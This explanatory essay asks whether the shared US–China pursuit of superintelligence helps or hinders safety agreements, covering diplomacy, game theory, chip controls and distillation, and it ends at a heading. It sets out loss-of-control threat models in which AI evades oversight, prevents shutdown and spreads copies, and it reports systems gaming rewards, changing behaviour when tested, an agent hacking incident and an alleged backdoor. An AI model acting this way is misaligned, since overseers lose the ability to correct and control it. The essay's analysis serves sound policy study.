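# Does the shared pursuit of superintelligence help or hinder safety agreements between the United States and China?

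## The question and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two countries furthest ahead in artificial intelligence, and leading firms in both say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many researchers think that such a system could escape human control. The two governments are therefore competing over a technology that could harm both countries if it escaped control, largely regardless of which one had built it.

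By September 2026 that accident had become a subject for heads of state. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between the two presidents. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could take all of humanity "off a cliff". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents ended their two-day summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The White House did announce a government dialogue on AI, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

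The shared goal could help or hinder safety agreements. Countries building the same dangerous technology may learn about the same dangers, and each benefits if the other is careful. But if both want to be first, each also has a reason to take less care and to suspect the other of doing so. Both countries now have a record of statements, meetings and refusals, which provides some evidence of which effect is stronger.

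### Superintelligence, AGI and "Super Intelligence"

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *AI as IA* (2025) gives it as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", whatever it runs on and whether or not it is conscious.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence, but definitions of it vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), defines it as matching the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement over whether AGI is years away or already here.

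Superintelligence is well above either. Genewein and colleagues exclude systems like AlphaGo, which surpassed people only at Go, and they compare a superintelligence with large groups of experts instead of individuals. They picture a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because human performance rises with the tools people have, and without a cut-off one could always object that humans would first build a superintelligence and then use it.

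A government can want AGI without wanting superintelligence. Software that did the work of an ordinary office employee would be worth a great deal to an economy and would presumably be easier to supervise. But AGI may lead to superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: more computing power, a new technical paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Programs can also be copied perfectly, memories included, so one AGI could soon become a very large number of them. Genewein and colleagues don't predict a fast transition, but they argue that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. They also treat intelligence as a continuum, with no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. This would be a problem for a treaty against superintelligence, which would need a threshold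 that inspectors could measure.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The term therefore now has a second, much broader meaning in Washington. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives, and so includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The spelling helps to distinguish the two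 senses, because industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the administration writes "Super Intelligence". Washington calls its new talks with Beijing the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but this name is not evidence that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence. Beijing calls the same talks the AI Dialogue.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions must all hold. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. It must tend to use them against people's wishes, either because somebody instructs it to or because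 training left it with goals that nobody intended. And people must have deployed it where it can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing, financial systems or a power grid.

That describes the active form, in which AI systems undermine oversight. There is also a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both. Rivals have particular reason to think about the passive form, since competitive pressure could lead a government into it even if no AI system undermines oversight.

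The argument that a superintelligence would harm its builder as much as a rival assumes that developers specify a goal imperfectly or that training instils a different one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach once the system is shut down, so a sufficiently capable system has an incentive to acquire resources and prevent shutdown. It can spread copies of itself through the internet. People may then be harmed even if the system isn't hostile to them or their country, for instance because it consumes resources they need. This argument applies whichever country builds the system. If anything, the builder is more exposed, because the system already has access to the builder's networks. Rendall and colleagues conclude that a state might win the race hoping to lead a new world hierarchy, but find that the superintelligence leads it instead.

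Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In October, Rendall and colleagues also cited investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident did not involve anything close to a system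 nobody can stop, but it is relevant to the second condition, propensity, for which much of the earlier evidence came from laboratory tests.

Loss of control differs from misuse by third parties and military use by the rival because a country can suffer it by winning the race. If a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a biological weapon, both the United States and China lose, but they can work together against that danger while they continue to race, for example by guarding their models more closely. Fear of military use by the rival gives each country a reason to move faster, because what one side gains the other loses. Still, neither government wants a war by mistake. AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt states to automate nuclear launch, which is why Rendall and colleagues count war among the dangers of a race.

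### From ambition to agreement

The argument that the shared pursuit of superintelligence helps safety agreements depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that both countries are in fact pursuing superintelligence. The second is that the pursuit teaches each of them the danger, and that each comes to believe the other has learned it too. The third is that this mutual recognition leads them to some agreement.

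Company plans, such as the roadmap of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, are some evidence of an ambition to build superintelligence. Budgets, computing clusters and government plans that name superintelligence as an aim would be stronger evidence, because a firm may talk about superintelligence mainly to attract investors and staff. A government that treats AI chiefly as a way to modernise its factories and offices would be evidence against the ambition. An aim held by companies but not by their government is a weak basis for diplomacy, since companies do not sign treaties.

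In the second link, "mutual" means that each side must fear loss of control and believe that the other side fears it too. If officials in Washington fear it but think Beijing regards the idea as an American trick to slow China down, restraint will look to them like surrender, and their fear will not change their policy. The same is true with the capitals reversed. Good evidence would therefore be an official admission that a catastrophe could strike the speaker's own side, together with some sign that the other side believes the admission. Acts that require a sacrifice, such as holding back a finished model, are stronger evidence than speeches.

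It is also unclear whether pursuing superintelligence is what leads people to recognize its dangers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, works on building advanced AI and has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. But Giella also reports a call for a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders, who does not build AI, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the worry long before anyone could act on it. If that recognition comes from scientists, accidents or voters, the shared pursuit deserves little credit for it.

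Evidence for the third link would be an agreement aimed at loss of control, between governments that give this danger as their reason and keep to the terms even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. If governments acknowledged the danger for years but signed nothing, that would count against the link. An agreement reached for other reasons would not support it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has long run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival through periods of tension to mutual interest, not mutual trust. But that interest is in avoiding unintended escalation, which two nuclear powers would share even if neither had heard of superintelligence.

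### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. Track I covers talks between governments, conducted by people who can commit their countries. Track 1.5 brings serving officials together with outside experts in a less formal setting, and Track II is for private experts only. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of Track 1.5. It also describes how Track II talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization moved into official negotiation and produced the 1993 Oslo Accords.

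The line between official and unofficial dialogue is blurry. Pacific Forum (2024), the institute that ran the nuclear dialogue in its later years, acknowledges that people often disagree about the definitions. The dialogue itself shows why they might, since an agency of the US Defense Department paid for nearly all of it and the Chinese partners were think tanks affiliated with the army and the foreign ministry. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) includes former officials as well as current ones in its definition of Track 1.5. A nominally private expert may therefore speak with a ministry's approval, which makes an unofficial statement less independent but perhaps a better guide to official thinking.

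Track II dialogues bind nobody, but they can test ideas before governments have settled their positions. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the risk that experts who meet to discuss AI safety could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal what their own side's systems can do.

### What an agreement could contain

An agreement between the two governments could be anything from a glossary to an arms-control treaty. Five kinds of agreement form a rough scale from weakest to strongest, based on how much each side has to reveal or give up.

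1. A shared vocabulary. Even this takes work. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that American participants in Track II talks on autonomous weapons needed a while to grasp that their Chinese counterparts defined such weapons differently. A senior American official also recalled a Chinese official suggesting a "75% safety level", maybe as a joke, to the Americans' disbelief.
2. An incident channel, through which one government can quickly tell the other about an AI accident or ask about a suspicious event. US officials announced plans for such a line just before the September 2026 summit, as Kelly and colleagues describe. Neither side has to change how it builds anything, though each has to be willing to admit that something has gone wrong.
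3. An exchange of testing methods, so that both sides check their models for dangerous abilities in comparable ways. The worry about leaks begins to bite at this point, because a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal something about how to produce it.
4. Common red lines, meaning uses or capabilities that both governments declare off limits. Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons out of AI's hands is one candidate. Several nations have given assurances on that subject, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honour them.
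5. Verified limits on development, such as a cap on the computing power that goes into training a model, with some means for each side to check on the other. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Better algorithms may also, in the long run, put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware, and a cap on large computing clusters would then miss it.

Governments can skip steps on the scale, and a low step can be very useful if it gets a warning through in time. But low steps are weak evidence about the effect of the shared goal, because two countries in an all-out race could also want a glossary and a telephone line.

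### Three answers

Some argue that the shared goal makes agreement more likely, because both countries run the same risk of losing control of superintelligence. Others argue that it makes agreement less likely, because each side will accept even a large risk of catastrophe rather than let the other get there first. A third group rejects the premise, arguing either that China is not racing towards superintelligence or that the prospects for agreement depend on something else, such as trust between the governments or the wider state of their relations. Some people combine these views. In one article, Rendall and colleagues argue that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, that fear of losing one could push governments into a reckless gamble, and that China does not yet appear to be racing.

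## The case that a shared goal makes agreement more likely

People who expect the shared goal to help usually argue from self-interest, which requires very little trust. In April 2026, three American policy specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, went to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. They wrote afterwards in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that common cause with China on such risks "is not a concession. It is a strategic choice." The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, made a similar argument in August in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), saying that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a focus on risk could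 turn two "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers".

Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Leading developers in the United States and China are building the same kind of system.
2. Neither side knows how to control a superintelligence.
3. If either side loses control of one, both countries suffer.
4. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepts most of this. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he doubts that today's main method of teaching AI human values, using people's feedback, will work on a superintelligence. He thinks one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everybody will take global collaboration. He also thinks it is "better to slow down a bit".

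An AI disaster could hurt both countries without causing human extinction. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an estimate that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to the COVID pandemic's. So even an American official who didn't care about China would have a reason to hope that Chinese laboratories keep their systems contained.

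The shared goal could help the United States and China reach agreements in two ways, apart from the danger itself, which also threatens countries like Brazil that aren't leading contenders to build superintelligence. Each can offer to restrain its own development in exchange for the other's restraint, which a bystander can't do. Each also has engineers who understand from their own work what the other is worried about.

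A country could want its rival to be careful without being careful itself. A shared goal therefore most easily leads to agreements that make the rival safer and require little sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has an incentive to give away solutions to the control problem. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to declare jointly that advances in alignment and control are a public good. Such steps make sense even if neither country will slow down, as the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues. Making the case for limits on development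 requires showing that racing is bad for the country that races.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They take the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and work out what else would follow if those assumptions were true. They don't argue that superintelligence is near, or that it would probably escape control.

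The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to arrive suddenly, because a rival could match gradual progress or attack the project before it succeeded. It would also have to neutralise the nuclear weapons that now deter attack. The case also assumes that governments act rationally to protect their own survival and understand what superintelligence would mean, since a government that didn't understand this would have no motive to race.

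Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. One is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China would have good reason to stop the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could escape this danger only under one of three conditions:

- China has not noticed the importance of superintelligence. But then the United States has nobody to race against.
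- The United States keeps its progress secret. But energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. But this means a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Espionage doesn't resolve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead shrinks, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

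The next danger is loss of control. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the country that built it, so the power that makes superintelligence so valuable would also make an accident as severe as it could be. An accident is also more likely if abilities jump suddenly, because researchers would have very little time to develop new methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems may fail.

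The remaining danger is the concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would make a coup much easier, so an American project could end democracy in America even if it was meant to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism.

If all this is right, each government would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. The main problem is then whether each can be confident about what the other will do, and Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that it can. They expect a superintelligence project to need data centres too large to hide. They also think inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian AI, at least until more efficient training methods make large data centres unnecessary.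 They see political will as the bigger obstacle, and quote the arms-control scholar Allan Krass, who argued that verification depends on "a mutually shared recognition of the futility and danger of the arms race".

They also concede that a rational government might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of their own superintelligence. If they see a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't, they will build it, however much they fear the technology.

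The argument counters only people who expect a sudden and decisive military advantage, a narrower group than its conclusion may suggest. An official who expects AI to strengthen the economy and the army gradually can still want to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish the pursuit of a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. That distinction is harder to apply when the same companies sell AI to ordinary businesses and name superintelligence as their goal.

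### Dangers that remain for the winner

Winning might be a bad outcome even without a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the view that a nation serves its own interest by hurrying to build AGI before its competitors. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

- AGI with goals its makers didn't intend takes power from humanity.
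- A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to prevent its adversary from obtaining AGI.
- Rapid advances in AI disrupt one part of society after another until the whole system collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems that each do as they are told, because competition punishes anyone who refuses.

Better alignment techniques would directly remove only the risk of AGI with unintended goals. Addressing the other risks also requires laws, treaties and institutions, and a race leaves little time to build them. Racing would also make the technical work less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous ability does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

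Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that proponents of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. A small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one would be hard to keep, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They take no position on whether a country should race if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that starts racing gives its opponent a reason to race too.

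The same two authors, with Matthew Rendall, later applied the argument to superintelligence. They name three risks of a race: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and there is no guarantee that it will be the United States. A race could lead to war because AI is so hard to count that both sides might enter a crisis expecting to prevail. It also makes loss of control more likely because it rewards developers who skip precautions, and the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

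Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence is aligned.

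These papers make a good case that a race would be unwise for both countries, but they are much weaker evidence that governments will see it that way. They are also not independent of one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Dung also co-wrote, uses a formal model to argue that a moratorium serves each state's interest once that state fears loss of control enough. It acknowledges that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one.

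### A common understanding of the danger

The shared goal may help both sides recognize the same dangers, because engineers who pursue the same thing run into the same failures. Some systems break rules to gain reward, and some can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A Chinese engineer who has watched a model do either will understand an American warning about it without much persuasion. A proposal by Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, depends on this kind of familiarity. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong calls on both governments to set up a joint committee that would write tests for power-seeking and other hazardous behaviour, and give scientists a safe channel for comparing "red flags" in their models.

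A country that thought superintelligence was impossible would have no reason to bargain over it. It might sign a ban, since it would lose nothing by promising not to build it. But it would be very unlikely to admit inspectors or give up computing clusters for that promise, and it would probably suspect that the other side wanted these concessions for another purpose. An essay in China-US Focus, a policy journal, accordingly treats "a shared understanding of risk" as a more realistic basis for cooperation than strategic trust.

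There are some signs of such an understanding. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries have begun to talk publicly about AGI and safety together. Xiao names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai. Xiao also cites the Hugging Face incident, in which an open-source model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent. This shows that Chinese technology can be useful in an American emergency, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation, because anyone can use an open-source model without asking its maker for help.

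Governments seem to be converging as well, though on a wider set of dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four that recur in policy documents around the world:

- the escalation of cyberattacks
- help with biological or chemical weapons
- large-scale manipulation of people
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control

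AI rules are becoming more alike too. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar threshold. Governments are also moving towards testing models before release and reporting serious incidents promptly.

This is good evidence that rivals can recognise the same AI risks, but weaker evidence about the effect of a shared goal. The essay describes uncontrollable systems as the most debated of the four dangers. The other three mostly concern what people do with AI, and a government can fear them even if it has no interest in superintelligence. The countries the essay cites include Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

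The main difficulty for the argument from common understanding is that both sides have to believe in the danger of something they want. A company that has staked its future on superintelligence, or a politician who has promised to win the race, has a motive to read uncertain evidence as reassuring. They might, for example, assume that engineers will solve alignment first and then build only safe systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that leading AI companies promote this idea in particular. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or become complacent if the first AGI systems appear to behave well.

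The precedents in GCSP's August essay, which include the ozone layer and infectious disease, mostly lack this complication. No government hoped to gain supremacy from ozone depletion. Nuclear proliferation, which the essay also mentions, is a closer comparison because states both wanted and feared the weapons.

Ambitious developers can still recognize danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and their companies continued to build it. Ambition may distort developers' confidence that they can manage a danger more than their ability to see it. A developer that trusts its own precautions but doubts a rival's has good reason to want the rival to be careful, and much less reason to accept a limit on itself. The case for a shared interest is therefore stronger for exchanging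 safety methods than for capping development.

The two sides may also share only some concerns about AI. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, their engineers may recognise the failures of current models without sharing the fear of superintelligence. However, the same post reports that Chinese laboratory leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement.

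Even if both sides understand a warning, they may not both believe it. A syndicated column in Jewish World Review reports that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The column concludes that the harder task is to persuade Chinese officials that safety isn't a way of holding their country back. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, therefore proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own decisions but learns more about the other's precautions. Suspicion can affect even technical warnings. Xiao recounts that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

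## The case that a shared goal makes agreement less likely

Katzke and Futerman concluded that each government would most prefer that neither raced, but other people think each would rather win. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An official who believes this has a reason to hurry when a rival announces that it wants to build superintelligence.

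### A prize worth a broken promise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the argument for it from four assumptions:

- AGI, or something similarly powerful, is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough superiority for "complete world domination".
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
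- Some other country is racing, or probably will.

When leading firms in a rival country say that they are pursuing superintelligence, it becomes easier to believe that another country is racing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a small lead in AI could become decisive. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of research in a year. The resulting system might find a way to locate hidden nuclear submarines, or design a missile shield that no retaliation could get through. Nuclear weapons would then no longer protect the rival.

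The prospects for a promise of restraint depend on how each country ranks the possible outcomes. The table shows three rankings from game theory, each from one country's point of view, with 1 as the best outcome and 4 as the worst.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| It races alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It holds back alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |

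Katzke and Futerman see the situation as a trust dilemma, but supporters of racing think it is a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, a country that races wins the prize if its rival holds back and avoids subjugation if its rival races too. Each country therefore does better by breaking a promise to hold back, whatever the other does.

Countries can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that cooperation becomes rational if the players expect to keep playing indefinitely, because a player who cheats loses the benefits of cooperating in later rounds. But if one country gained a decisive advantage, the game would end and the winner would have no later rounds to fear. Similarly, Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that once the United States had such an advantage, the usual forms of international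 pressure could no longer hold it to a promise to respect China's sovereignty.

The argument is much weaker if the advantage is not decisive. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads might be enough to deter the winner. The two countries would then have to continue dealing with each other, so a reputation for keeping promises would still be useful.

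### The security dilemma

A shared goal can make agreement less likely even if neither country wants world domination. Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for situations in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any other country's coast.

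Jervis thinks the dilemma is driven most by the harm a state suffers if it cooperates and the other doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that one surprise could destroy has to act on ambiguous signs. American officials disagreed about this before they built the hydrogen bomb, which they called "the super". Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead for a while. Advocates of the programme replied: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

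With superintelligence, the dilemma might begin when American companies build larger data centres, encouraged by a government that doesn't want to depend on China's goodwill. Chinese officials couldn't tell whether the computers would design medicines or weapons, since the same model could do both, and they couldn't be sure that a later president would share this one's intentions. So they would support their own laboratories and try to obtain American technology. Washington would take this as proof of hostile plans and speed up, which would give China more reason to do the same.

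The spiral gets worse when a government that knows its own motives are defensive assumes that its rival knows this too, and concludes that only an aggressor would object. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way in 1949 when he told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience.

Jervis also describes ways out of the security dilemma. Inspections can relieve immediate fears, and governments can split a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. But these remedies work only if a government can survive finding out that its rival has cheated. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within months, an inspector who found it halfway through might be too late. The belief in a sudden and decisive advantage therefore makes the dilemma far worse, even if the belief is false. Frelinger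 and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research organisation RAND, see serious danger for the United States in an all-out race driven by this belief. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. In Jervis's terms, this would reduce the harm from being exploited, so Washington could trust China a little more.

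### The American version

American officials have mostly said that the United States should stay ahead and negotiate from that position. In July, President Trump confirmed that he would discuss AI with Xi Jinping and added, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in May that Washington could talk to Beijing because "we are in the lead". According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), he also called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it".

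Some AI companies make a similar case. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Washington to tighten chip controls and "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its safety argument is that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It supports talks with Chinese experts, but predicts that they will go best when the United States has a large advantage.

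Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its views. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that superintelligence would settle the contest, but it leaves more room for agreements, because the two sides would have to keep dealing with each other.

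The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, was more sceptical before the September summit. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) urged Trump to reject any deal that weakened controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them, and doubted that guardrails would constrain China unless the United States could verify and enforce them. These doubts have little to do with superintelligence, and the US government might be just as suspicious of China if it thought superintelligence impossible. Harding's evidence that China is an unreliable partner includes slow purchases of soybeans and a faltering order for Boeing aircraft.

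Negotiating from strength may also frighten the other side. Jervis warns that when a state becomes secure by growing much stronger than its neighbours, the neighbours tend to arm themselves because it can exploit them. It is also unclear when Washington's lead would be large enough for it to trade some of that lead away. Harding cites an estimate that China's AI industry could overcome its shortage of computing power in 24 to 36 months, so chip controls may not give Washington leverage for long.

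### Chip controls and the Chinese version

Chips are the main source of this leverage. Developers need huge numbers of them to train and run large models. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. The United States and its allies make the most advanced chips. In 2019, according to Asia Times, Washington barred the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In October 2022 it banned exports of Nvidia's high-end AI processors to China, and a year later it extended the restrictions to more of ASML's machines.

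Export controls don't fully block China's access to restricted chips. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the controls allow because they cover sales but not remote use. Even so, Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter rules would give the United States about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

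Many Chinese commentators think that the purpose is to hold their country back, and that American talk of safety has the same purpose. According to Asia Times, a commentary in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, argued that Washington no longer expects to defeat China and is trying to prolong its advantage. The columnist Chen Xia expected the September talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses" and accused the United States of seeking global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind.

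A newspaper commentary and a columnist's views are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but the suspicion is understandable. In the same document, Anthropic calls for dialogue on safety and recommends restricting China's computing power to "slow their AI advances". A Chinese official who reads both proposals could reasonably wonder whether a joint limit on training would serve safety or slow China's progress.

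Even a relaxation of the controls has caused distrust. Researchers at Fudan University describe reports that the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a good but not cutting-edge chip. Under rules from January 2026, the chips must pass through the United States for testing, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. The detour increased Chinese fears that somebody could tamper with the chips or install backdoors. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Trump said this was because China wanted to develop its own, but the Fudan researchers thought this explanation played down the American conditions.

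### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a common technique, but Anthropic and other American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy their models' abilities. Before the May summit, the White House science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China. On 8 September, sixteen days before the presidents met again, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of the same thing, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July, according to Reuters.

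The chip controls partly caused the dispute. Asia Times reports that Chinese firms turned to distillation as Washington tightened the controls, because it gives comparable results at a fraction of the cost. American officials then cite the copying as a reason for more restrictions. Each side can see its own conduct as a response to the other's, much as in Jervis's spiral.

The accusations hurt the prospects for an agreement on superintelligence mainly by damaging trust. American officials may ask why companies that evade the terms of a user account would obey a limit on training. Chinese officials may see the accusations as another attempt to cut off their companies. But if Chinese laboratories keep up largely by copying American models, as the Americans complain, the argument for racing is weaker, because slower American progress would slow the Chinese laboratories too. They might catch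 up, but they would find it harder to pull ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

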